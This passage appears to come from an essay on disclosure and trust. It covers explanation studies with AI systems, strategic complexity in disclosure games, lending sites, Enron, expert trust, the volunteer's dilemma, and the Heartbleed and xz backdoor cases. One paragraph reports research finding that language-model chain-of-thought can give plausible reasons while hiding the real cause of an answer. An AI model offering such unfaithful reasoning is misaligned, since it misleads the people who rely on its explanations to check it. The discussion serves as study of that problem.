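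Published material could produce the same mistake. A reader who scrolls through a company's accounts or a program's code recognises headings, totals and comments, and may mistake that for understanding the whole. This is an inference from the experiments, which concerned household devices and did not measure trust. If it is right, asking readers to explain the material in their own words should make them less confident that they understand it.

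In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen explains why the feeling of understanding matters even when it is false. People have limited time and must decide when to stop thinking about a question. They can't first establish that they have the right answer, because that would take all the thinking they are trying to save. So they rely on the feeling of understanding, and when an idea seems clear and everything seems to fit together, they assume they understand it and move on.

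A feeling of clarity usually accompanies understanding. A person who understands a subject sees how its parts connect, can easily explain new cases and can pass the explanation on to others. But a system of ideas can offer the same ease without being true. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which have a ready explanation for every event, and the simple scores that institutions use to rank people and projects. Someone misled by false clarity feels as satisfied as someone who has found the truth, so she has no particular reason to look further. Nguyen also discusses people who design such systems on purpose, but the feeling misleads readers even if nobody intended it.

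Nguyen offers a philosophical account rather than an experimental finding, and a simpler explanation may cover part of the evidence. Sadeghi and colleagues draw on work by Vasconcelos and others, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the effort of doing the task themselves. If checking an explanation is as hard as the task, accepting the machine's answer saves work. A person could do this without believing they had understood the explanation. This would explain why people switch to the machine's answer, but it doesn't so easily explain why they then feel more confident in it, as participants in the SAL3 experiment did.

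### Experiments in which explanations failed to persuade

Other researchers have given people baseless explanations and seen little effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants could revise their answers after seeing the guesses of a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

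In a study by Spillner and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it contradicted them, whether or not they saw explanations. Ten of the 40 people who saw no explanations switched at least once, as did seven of the 40 who saw them. Yet on a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and the study found no significant differences in people's willingness to switch or their opinion of the AI.

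In the Eurovision experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but ChatGPT's explanations sometimes praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo. No participant remarked on this, and most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible. This fits Nguyen's account better than the switching rates do, since people stopped examining explanations even though they weren't acting on them.

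In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested 37 school pupils on a website that recommends mathematics exercises. One group read that an exercise was recommended because the algorithm had calculated it. This placebic explanation had no significant effect on trust compared with no explanation, and the pupils who read it gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Real explanations, which compared the pupil's level with the difficulty of the exercise, raised trust on a measure that combined several questions, but made no significant difference on a single question about trust. Ooge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nourani and others in which placebic explanations made people think that an image-recognition system was less accurate.

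Spillner and colleagues suggest that their participants stuck to their answers because they had already committed to them. That can't fully explain the contrast, because the SAL3 participants also answered first and many of them switched. Sample size may explain part of it, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected with 12 or 13 pupils per group. The wording may matter too, because a pupil can see that "the algorithm calculated it" explains nothing, whereas a figure such as 86.36% looks like evidence. However, a sentence that was nearly as empty seemed to work in the meal app.

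### What readers can judge for themselves

Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the results depend largely on whether the reader can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. They call this the assessability of the task, and it is different from difficulty. A maze may be hard to solve, but anyone can trace a finished solution with a finger. A novice at chess often can't tell a good move from a bad one even after seeing it. They combine assessability with genuineness, meaning how far an explanation reflects the way the system actually reached its answer. The resulting grid has four cells, with these expected effects:

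| | Answer easy to assess | Answer hard to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine explanation | Little effect, or less trust if it exposes a flaw | Often more trust, sometimes too much |
| Misleading explanation | Little effect while the system does well, but may excuse its visible errors | More trust, with errors hidden |

A genuine explanation can expose a flaw. One classifier seemed to recognise wolves in photographs, but its explanation showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. People who saw the explanation rightly trusted the classifier less.

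The grid fits the contrary results fairly well. Eurovision participants guessed correctly 63% to 70% of the time on their own, so many had good reason to trust their own ear over the AI's advice. The pupils had just attempted the exercises, so they could judge whether the website had assessed their level correctly. Participants in the stroke and water experiment had much less basis for judging the answers. But Sadeghi and colleagues already knew the results of the earlier studies when they sorted them into the grid, and their own experiment covers only the cell for misleading explanations of answers that are hard to assess. They did not vary how hard the answers were to assess, so other differences between their experiment and the Eurovision one could also explain the contrast in results.

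Genuine explanations can also make readers worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw exactly how the model had calculated it from features such as the apartment's size. The calculation was simple, and the disclosure was complete and honest. Yet the people who saw it were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, so they had a lower detection rate in the Bayes formula.

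Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought information overload was the likely cause, because readers busy with the model's workings paid less attention to the apartment's odd features. Sadeghi and colleagues read the result as a sign that people overrely on a transparent model, following it whether it is right or wrong. Overloaded readers might do better with less material or a prompt that points out the unusual feature, while overreliant readers would need a reason to doubt the model.

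Experts can sometimes make good use of a genuine explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The professionals had AI assistance that hid its workings in some sessions and showed them in others. When they used the AI to review marks they had already made, the transparent version improved their detection of individual events by a median of about 30% over the opaque one, though reviewing took longer. The professionals knew what an awakening looks like in a recording, so they could compare the AI's reasons with the evidence. The sample is tiny, but this is one of few experiments with professionals doing their own work.

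Even trained professionals can miss bias in an AI model that explains its predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model that explained its predictions reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

### Explanations from current systems

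The experiments up to 2024 used mock-ups, simple models or, in the Eurovision case, text from an early version of ChatGPT. More recent work has found the same problem with more realistic tasks. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people evaluate six job applicants from their CVs, with an algorithm's assessment of each. The assessment was accurate for three applicants and put the suitability of the other three 40% too low. Half the participants also received explanations.

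Participants trusted the inaccurate assessments less and departed from them, largely because the assessments violated their expectations. Explanations had little effect on how closely people followed accurate assessments, but people given an explanation stayed closer to the inaccurate ones. They could have caught the error from the CV, but gave the algorithm more weight because it came with reasons. This result doesn't fit the simplest form of the assessability grid well, since participants could partly judge the answer and the explanation still misled them.

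Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. The added reliance helped people when the answer was correct, but the explanations gave them little help in telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

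Many systems also display a chain of thought, a text in which the model appears to work through the problem before answering. A reader may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer, which would make it a genuine explanation in the sense of the grid, but it often isn't one. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues, who found that these texts can leave out what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues rearranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models then favoured "A" on new questions and justified it with sensible arguments that did not mention the pattern, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign of the cause.

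Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the correct answer, and they can consult the sources to check it.

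## How disclosers can exploit what readers cannot check

Disclosers can usually influence how hard their material is to read. One with bad news can publish the truth in a form that few readers will fully understand, and nobody could accuse the discloser of lying or withholding anything.

### A truthful report in twenty pieces

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) had 294 people play a game for money at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired the players at random and made one the sender and the other the reader. The computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, with every number equally likely. The sender couldn't misreport the number but could choose how many parts the report would have, from 1 to 20. With one part, the reader saw the number itself. With 20, the reader saw 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to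 the secret number. The reader then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator.

Readers earned more the closer they came to the secret number, while senders earned more the higher the reader guessed. If the number was 2 and the reader guessed 2, the reader earned 110 units and the sender lost 29. If the reader guessed 5, the reader earned 75 and the sender 38. (A dollar was worth 150 units.)

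If unravelling were complete, every sender with a number above 1 would send the simplest report, and readers would guess 1 whenever they saw a long one.

The players behaved quite differently. Senders used more than five parts in 57% of rounds, and they used long reports mostly for low numbers:

| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more parts | Reports with 5 or fewer parts | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
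| 1 | 72.8% | 14.5% | 2.18 |
| 3 | 61.6% | 19.0% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 39.0% | 34.4% | 5.17 |
| 7 | 19.8% | 58.3% | 6.89 |
| 10 | 9.4% | 79.6% | 9.60 |

Most readers did the sums well, and the median guess was right for every secret number. But when a report had 20 parts, the average guess was 4.11, while the average secret number was 3.46. Some of this gap came from readers who ran out of time, because the computer then guessed at random for them. Excluding those rounds, readers still guessed about half a point too high. Some of the remaining gap arose because readers who misjudge a 1 can only guess too high, but readers of long reports also guessed slightly too high on numbers in the middle of the range.

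Long reports were therefore profitable. When earnings are counted from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if readers had always known the number, while senders with a 10 earned about 4% less.

### Naivety and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues tested whether readers guessed too high because they didn't realise that senders used long reports to hide low numbers. After the last round, they asked players what the average secret number had been when reports had 16 to 20 parts. They classed the 12.6% whose answer was too high as naive. But the average answer was 2.5, below the true figure of 3.6. The same players had guessed 4.2 on average when reading such reports. Most of them knew in general that a long report was bad news, but they didn't apply this to the report they were reading.

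Overconfidence helps explain why. After the game, 160 of the players took a paid test in which they added up four sets of 20 numbers, and 33.8% overestimated how many sums they had got right.

A reader who overrates her arithmetic won't allow enough for error. Suppose she adds up a long report and gets 7. The true number was 7 in only about 5% of the reports with 15 or more parts, and 3 or less in 56% of them. Players who finished a test sum in time got it right about 72.5% of the time. If wrong totals are spread evenly over the other nine numbers, Bayes' rule implies that a total of 7 is right only about 56% of the time, and that the true number averages about 5.5. A reader who gets 1 can be about 85% sure. The overconfident reader trusts both totals equally, so she guesses 7 when she gets 7.

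Jin and colleagues built a statistical model of the readers to compare the two explanations. With readers who made arithmetic errors but correctly allowed for them, the model predicted guesses that were too low on secret numbers from 4 to 7. In fact readers guessed slightly too high. Adding the 12.6% of naive readers hardly improved the prediction, while adding overconfidence brought it close to the real guesses. The researchers measured overconfidence with a test of four sums, so the result is better evidence that overconfidence matters than of how much it matters.

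### Why feedback did not help

After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the reader's guess. Readers improved a little, and their average error on reports with 15 or more parts fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Meanwhile, senders whose number was 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 parts to 16, and senders whose number was 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. Another 66 people played without feedback, and their errors on long reports were about as large as those of the players who got it.

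Feedback teaches readers well about what senders are doing, but most readers already knew that. They needed to learn how often their own sums were wrong, but Jin and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may take good news about their performance more seriously than bad news. In a further test, before 70 players did the sums, the researchers told them how often each answer occurred. The players still overestimated the lowest numbers by nearly a point. The error was smaller than in the game, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

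Feedback worked much better in a simpler game. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) used the game that Montero and Sheth later extended, in which senders show a number from 1 to 5 or say nothing. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 showed it, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet, which was their best choice because readers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Readers rightly believed that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they guessed too high because they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3.

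The 324 players in the main sessions played 45 rounds. When they learned the number after every round and took turns in both roles, they ended up close to the theoretical prediction. Taking turns without feedback made little difference. Telling players late in the session how often senders had revealed each number wasn't enough either. Outside the laboratory, people are more likely to get general information like this, if they get any. A diner who eats at a restaurant that doesn't post its hygiene grade rarely finds out what the grade was.

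In one game, a reader who has seen several silent senders turn out to have a 1 can learn that silence means 1. In the other, there is no such rule for working out what a 20-part report adds up to, so she has to rely on her own reading and judge how far to trust that reading.

### Going easy on welcome news

A reader who knows that vagueness is suspicious may still not want to infer what it hides. Hagenbach and Saucet tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (2022) by giving readers an intelligence test. Senders then saw either a rough measure of their reader's rank or a meaningless rank. Their messages had to be true but could give a range of ranks instead of one.

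In one version of the game, the sender earned more if the reader guessed a good rank. A vague message therefore suggested a poor rank, and a sceptical reader should have assumed the worst rank in the range. In another version, the sender earned more if the reader guessed a poor rank, so a sceptical reader should have assumed the best rank in the range. In every version, readers earned more for accurate guesses.

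Over 2,000 games, readers were less sceptical when scepticism meant accepting that they had done badly on an intelligence test than when the rank meant nothing. They were no more sceptical than usual when scepticism led to a flattering conclusion, perhaps because they were already reasoning as well as they could. Readers who did better on the test were more sceptical in general.

These readers were thinking about their own intelligence, so the result may not fully apply to beliefs about other people and institutions. But Hagenbach and Saucet mention consumers who would like to believe that a product is ethically made. Someone who has invested with a fund manager, or who depends on a technology every day, has a similar reason to hope that vague reassurance is true, and a discloser could exploit that hope.

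### Borrowers who said they could be trusted

Lenders on Prosper.com, an American website where people lend to strangers, risked their own money on what borrowers wrote. The site verified certain facts about borrowers and gave each a credit grade, but borrowers could also write whatever they liked in an open text box. In economic theory, these statements are cheap talk, and a careful lender should give them little weight.

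Michels (2012), in *Do Unverifiable Disclosures Matter?*, used a lending site's public records to test whether lenders responded to unverifiable disclosures by borrowers. Each additional disclosure of this kind was associated with an interest rate 1.27 percentage points lower and 8% more bidding. These are correlations, but they are large enough to matter to any borrower.

The lower rates would make sense if borrowers who wrote more were also more likely to repay. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, tested this with a separate sample of 1,493 loan requests posted on Prosper in June 2006 and June 2007. They counted how many of six claims each borrower made: that they were trustworthy, successful, hardworking, moral, religious, or had suffered economic hardship. Then they checked the status of the funded loans two years later.

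| Claims made | Loans | In default | Repaid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.2% | 38.9% |
| One | 261 | 18.4% | 33.0% |
| Two | 215 | 24.2% | 31.2% |
| Three | 110 | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Four or more | 52 | 28.8% | 19.2% |

Lenders responded in the opposite way, offering more money at lower interest rates the more claims a borrower made. Borrowers who called themselves trustworthy attracted offers averaging 121% of the sum they wanted, compared with 82% for those who didn't. Claims to be successful also attracted money but had no relation to repayment.

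Of the 155 borrowers in default, 9.7% had made four or more claims, compared with 6.5% of the other 573. By Bayes' rule, a lender who read four or more claims should have multiplied her odds that the borrower would not default by about 0.67 (6.5/9.7). She could have got some of this warning from the credit grade, because borrowers with worse grades made more claims. When Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for credit grade and other characteristics, more claims still went with worse repayment, but the evidence was only borderline.

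Other studies of lending websites support this. *How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness* reports that certain combinations of explanations, such as explaining a past problem and acknowledging responsibility for it, helped borrowers get loans but were associated with worse repayment two years later. Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, found that Prosper borrowers with social ties on the site got loans more often and at lower interest rates, although most were more likely to pay late or default.

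The borrowers need not have been lying. Many may have thought themselves trustworthy and then lost a job. The lenders' mistake was to treat a statement as evidence that a borrower would repay, when borrowers who would default were at least as likely to make it.

### Enron's footnotes

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after reporting profits that were partly fictitious. It had used partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to make its accounts look better. Enron did disclose, in notes to its accounts, that it had done business with partnerships managed by one of its own senior officers.

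James Chanos, who ran a fund that bet on falling share prices, told a congressional committee in 2002 that he and his colleagues had read these notes repeatedly before the collapse and could not work out how the partnerships affected Enron's finances. Like the wary buyer in Milgrom's model, he treated what he couldn't understand as a bad sign. He had other reasons for suspicion, including Enron's poor return on the money it invested, and his fund began betting against the shares in November 2000. Most analysts who followed the company were still recommending the shares a year later, a few weeks before the bankruptcy.

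Enron's board later appointed a committee under William Powers, a law professor, to investigate. In its February 2002 report, the committee concluded that the notes were obtuse and did not convey the substance of the dealings. It also found that some managers had been strongly inclined to say as little as possible, so the length and difficulty of the notes were at least partly a choice.

Enron also deceived its readers. It kept debts off its books in breach of accounting rules, and in November 2001 it had to restate several years of profits. Even a perfect reader of the notes could not have found everything, so Enron is only partly a case of material that was public but not understood. The public part went largely undetected because few people read the notes, and those who did couldn't turn them into a definite accusation. Chanos could profit from his suspicion without proving it, but a journalist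 or regulator would have needed to say what was wrong.

### Can transparency itself manipulate?

Senders in the laboratory and managers at Enron made their material hard to follow, but some philosophers argue that even a clear disclosure can manipulate people. Hao Wang makes this argument about algorithms in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), drawing on Michel Foucault's idea of disciplinary power, which leads people to measure and correct themselves against a norm. When an organisation reveals how its algorithm judges people, it also tells them how to behave. If it presents the algorithm as scientific, they may adopt its standards as their own without asking who chose them.

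Suppose a lender publishes the formula behind its credit scores, and the formula rewards people for keeping old accounts open. Borrowers do so and come to think of it as responsible behaviour. Evaluators could confirm that the lender applies the formula as published, which would give the public good reason to think the lender honest. But nobody would have examined whether the formula was fair or whose interests it served. Wang concludes that making an algorithm transparent isn't enough if the power relations behind it don't change.

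Ulrik Franke replied the same year in *How Much Should You Care About Algorithmic Transparency as Manipulation?* He separates Wang's factual claim, that disclosure creates norms, from the judgement that this is bad, which doesn't follow from it. Two people can accept Wang's account of how a credit score shapes behaviour and still disagree about whether to object, since one may think the behaviour it encourages is sensible.

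Michael Klenk agrees with Wang that transparency can manipulate but disagrees about why. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), he proposes that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence helps people see the reasons that bear on a decision, and he rejects the view that they must exploit some weakness in their victims. Franke returned to the question in 2024 and connected Klenk's account with Isaiah Berlin's concept of positive liberty, the freedom to be one's own master rather than merely free from interference.

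The choice between these views affects which disclosers count as manipulators. The senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment would probably count either way, since they profited from readers' overconfidence and didn't care whether a report helped the reader. A company that releases a huge archive to win the public's confidence, without caring whether anyone learns from it, would be manipulative on Klenk's account even if it had no particular weakness of readers in mind. A company that files the same archive only because the law requires it would not be, because it isn't trying to influence anyone. Readers of either archive would have the same evidence and the same detection rate. Klenk's account fits the problem of unwarranted confidence well, but it depends on motives, which outsiders usually can't observe.

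### When complexity is unavoidable

Much complexity has nothing to do with manipulation. A bank with operations in fifty countries can't describe its finances on one page. The average annual report that American companies file with their regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to figures that Jin and colleagues cite, and General Electric's 2014 report ran to 257 pages. Longer reports could reflect new rules and larger businesses as easily as evasion. The laboratory game can't settle how much real-world complexity is deliberate, because in the game a plain report was always possible and cost nothing.

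Field evidence suggests that some complexity is deliberate. Jin and colleagues cite research by Célérier and Vallée, who found that the more complex investment products banks sold to the public were more expensive and worse for buyers. The accounting researcher Feng Li found in 2008 that companies with lower earnings wrote annual reports that were harder to read. Li's finding looks like the pattern in the secret-number game, but bad results may simply take longer to explain than good ones.

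Readers can choose badly even when nobody has tried to confuse them. Jin and colleagues also describe a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of 23,894 employees of an American company, who chose from a large menu of health plans that differed only in premiums and cost sharing. The employer had given them all the facts they needed, but most chose a plan that was worse than another on the menu whatever happened to their health, and overpaid by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums.

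If complexity is sometimes unavoidable, readers should count it as weaker evidence against a discloser. Suppose 60% of sound disclosers publish complex material because their subject demands it, and 90% of faulty ones do, some from necessity and some to hide a fault. Seeing complex material then multiplies the odds that the discloser is sound by 0.6/0.9, so a reader who was 50% confident should become 40% confident. If everyone in a field has to publish complex material, as may be true of anyone who builds a superintelligence, complexity should not change the reader's confidence.

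When a discloser has an innocent reason for complexity, the complexity is not grounds for suspicion, but the material is just as hard to check. Evaluators are as likely to miss a fault in 20 million lines of necessary code as in 20 million lines of padding, so their failure to report one is no better evidence that the code is sound. A dishonest discloser can also add needless complexity to material that is already complex without standing out.

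Jin and colleagues suggest that requiring disclosures to be simple may be as important as requiring them to be truthful. Such a rule would work where a simple statement can include the facts that matter, such as the secret number or the full price of a loan. Elsewhere it would force disclosers to leave some of those facts out. Simple disclosures can also mislead, as with the single overhead figure that Charity Navigator relied on.

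## Relying on others to do the checking

The best reply to these worries is that the public doesn't need to understand a disclosure if experts do. Most airline passengers couldn't follow an aircraft's maintenance records, but they have good reason to board because engineers read the records and would ground an unsafe plane. Similarly, a charity's donors can rely on an accountant to check its accounts.

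A layperson who relies in this way on experts' evidence about a discloser borrows warrant from them. How much confidence she can borrow depends on her evidence that they did the work. In the earlier charity example, a donor who started with 50% confidence in the charity and knew that the detection rate was 0.9 could be 91% confident after a clean record. If she thinks there is only an 80% chance that the evaluators examined the accounts, the detection rate on her evidence falls to 0.72, and a clean record supports 78% confidence. If she thinks the chance is only 20%, a clean record supports 55% confidence.

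The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that she can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. After a disclosure, for instance, one evaluator might report a fault in the code and another might deny that it exists. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two options for the novice, assessing the issue herself and assessing how reliable the experts are. The first is extremely unpromising because she lacks the experts' training. For the second, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track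 records.

An expert's arguments give a novice limited help, because she can't tell whether most of the technical claims are true or whether they support the conclusion. She can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence that the first knows more. But quick, smooth replies may only show that the expert is a practised debater.

Agreement and credentials both rest on the opinions of other experts, since a university or professional body awards qualifications to people who have mastered what it considers correct. A guru's hundred followers give a novice no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that one expert's agreement with another adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If she would repeat her colleague's opinion either way, her agreement adds nothing,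 even if she is as reliable as he is.

The number of evaluators who check a disclosure matters less than their independence. Suppose each of ten evaluators would catch a serious fault half the time, and the prior probability of such a fault is 50%. If one evaluator finds nothing, confidence that there is no serious fault should rise to 67%. If all ten examine the material independently and find nothing, it should reach 99.9%. If only one examines it and finds nothing, and the other nine repeat that verdict, confidence should stay at 67%.

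The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume they are independent. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field commonly learn from the same third parties, even if they never influence each other directly.

A novice can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about her competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Still, a gap that size is a good reason to ask who paid an evaluator. A novice will find it harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

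Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something the rest of us don't. A car owner who can't diagnose an engine can also see whether it starts after a repair. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can put some trust in the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman admits novices often can't get track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to look up how often a witness has been right.

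### Experts whom only experts can recognise

Outsiders can judge experts by their track records only where they can see the results. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), calls a field obvious if the average adult can recognise its successes and subtle if only experts can. Aeronautical engineering is obvious, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Number theory is subtle, because a layperson can't tell a good proof from nonsense. Laypeople can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such link is a cognitive island, where a person already has to be an expert to find the experts.

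Nguyen suggests that morality and the appreciation of art may be islands, but allows that there may be no perfect islands. He calls fields that come close cognitive swamps. As an example, he discusses Elijah Millgram's suggestion that the mortgage crash happened partly because high finance was so hard for outsiders to check.

Software users can tell whether a program does what they want, but not whether it contains a hidden fault, because a program can run perfectly for years until somebody exploits the fault. The public has a similar problem in judging the people who search for faults. An evaluator who finds a fault can demonstrate it, perhaps by breaking into a computer while a journalist watches, but one who finds nothing has nothing to demonstrate. The public can therefore test an accusation much more easily than a clean verdict, even though the clean verdict is supposed to justify public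 confidence after a disclosure.

Nguyen argues that people with some skill in a field can recognise others who have more, and learn from them, even when novices can't identify the experts. He therefore rejects the conclusion of some philosophers that expert advice is useless in such fields because only novices need it. But people with bad judgement may also rely on that judgement to choose their advisers. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber, in which a person's mistakes lead her to advisers who reinforce them, even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest. Similarly, people who already trust a discloser may find the evaluators who approve of it the most sensible, and become more confident in it without having learned anything about it.

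### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Even when experts could easily find a fault, each may expect another to look for it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Any member of a group can act at a cost c, and if at least one does, every member gets a larger benefit b. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything. Each member would rather act than see the job left undone, but would prefer someone else to do it.

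Suppose n people could check a disclosure, and they all decide at the same moment without talking. If each were sure that someone else would check, none would bother, and if each were sure that nobody else would, all of them would. The standard solution is for each to check with the same probability, p, at which checking and not checking are equally attractive. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the calculation. Someone who checks gets b − c for certain. Someone who doesn't gets b only if at least one of the others checks. These are equal when the chance that none of the others checks, (1 − p)^(n − 1), is c/b. Nobody checks at all if this person doesn't either, so the chance of that is

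(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If checking costs a fifth of what it is worth, c/b is 0.2, which gives these results:

| Possible checkers | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

The chance that nobody checks rises toward 20% as the group grows, but never reaches it. Each added person makes everyone less willing to check, and this outweighs the benefit of having more possible checkers.

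In experiments, larger groups have done better than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer. They explain this with a model in which people's choices are partly random, which helps large groups because one volunteer is enough.

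Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people, who could each volunteer, at a cost of 5 or 8 euros, to secure 10 euros for every member of their group. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had a volunteer. The theory gives a group of 15 at the higher cost only about a 21% chance of having one. But the results for the largest groups come from only two groups of 39 and two of about 100.

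People may also volunteer because they want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), one member of each group missed out on a $10 bonus, and any other member could give up part of theirs to help. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, which suggests that they preferred helping to letting someone else help. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people explain how Linux, a free operating system, gets built even though programmers could leave the job to others. More than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid work to it.

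Checking a large disclosure differs from these games in ways that make the pessimistic prediction more likely to hold. It may take weeks and require rare skills, and fewer people were eager to volunteer in the games when helping cost more. Raising the cost from $1 to $4 reduced the share of eager volunteers from 22% to 15% if they stayed anonymous and from 36% to 19% if the researchers named them publicly. Volunteering in the games was also certain to produce the benefit, whereas an evaluator can spend weeks on a program and miss the fault.

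Confidence in the discloser can discourage checking, because people who think a fault is unlikely expect less benefit from looking for one. If publishing its code makes a company seem half as likely to be hiding something, b halves and c/b rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In the model, the chance that nobody checks is then nearly 40% when there are many possible checkers. Disclosure could therefore make faults less likely to be found by reassuring the people who could have checked, though this is an inference from the model, not an experimental result. Paying someone to check, such as an official auditor, avoids the dilemma by making the job one person's responsibility.

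### Many eyes on open-source code

Open-source programmers rely on the claim that a large enough group of readers will find any fault. Whether they find it depends on how many people read the code, as well as on how many could. If each of 1,000 qualified programmers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading the relevant lines and spotting the fault, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it falls to about 10%.

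OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2012 it gained a feature that let one computer keep a connection open by sending a short message to another and asking for it back. The new code did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the computer's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Another developer reviewed the code before its release and missed the mistake.

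Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, and hundreds of thousands of websites ran it, but the fault that became known as Heartbleed went unreported for two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it while testing the software's security as part of their jobs. The companies that depended on OpenSSL had been leaving its upkeep to a handful of developers, only one of them full-time. After the discovery, several large technology companies agreed to fund projects like OpenSSL.

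The fault in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the preparations back to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. In the summer of 2022, according to Securelist, a security company's blog, three identities, including Jia Tan, pressed Lasse Collin, the project's creator, to hand it over. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions, and one released in February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran it.

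Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later, though he was not auditing xz. In his announcement of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he explains that over the previous weeks he had noticed remote logins on a development version of Linux using too much processing power, and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. He at first blamed the people who package xz for that version of Linux, but then traced the problem to xz itself. He found the backdoor before it had reached most of the Linux versions that people use for everyday work.

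One part of the backdoor was only in the files that xz distributed for installation, so someone who read all the code in the project's public repository would have missed it. The usual checks against tampering did not catch it either, because the attacker was the person authorised to publish the software, as the security executive Feross Aboukhadijeh told Duo. The attacker, Jia Tan, had also built a track record by making useful contributions for about two years. Novices can use a track record to establish that someone is competent, but a competent person who plans to betray them also has a reason to build one.

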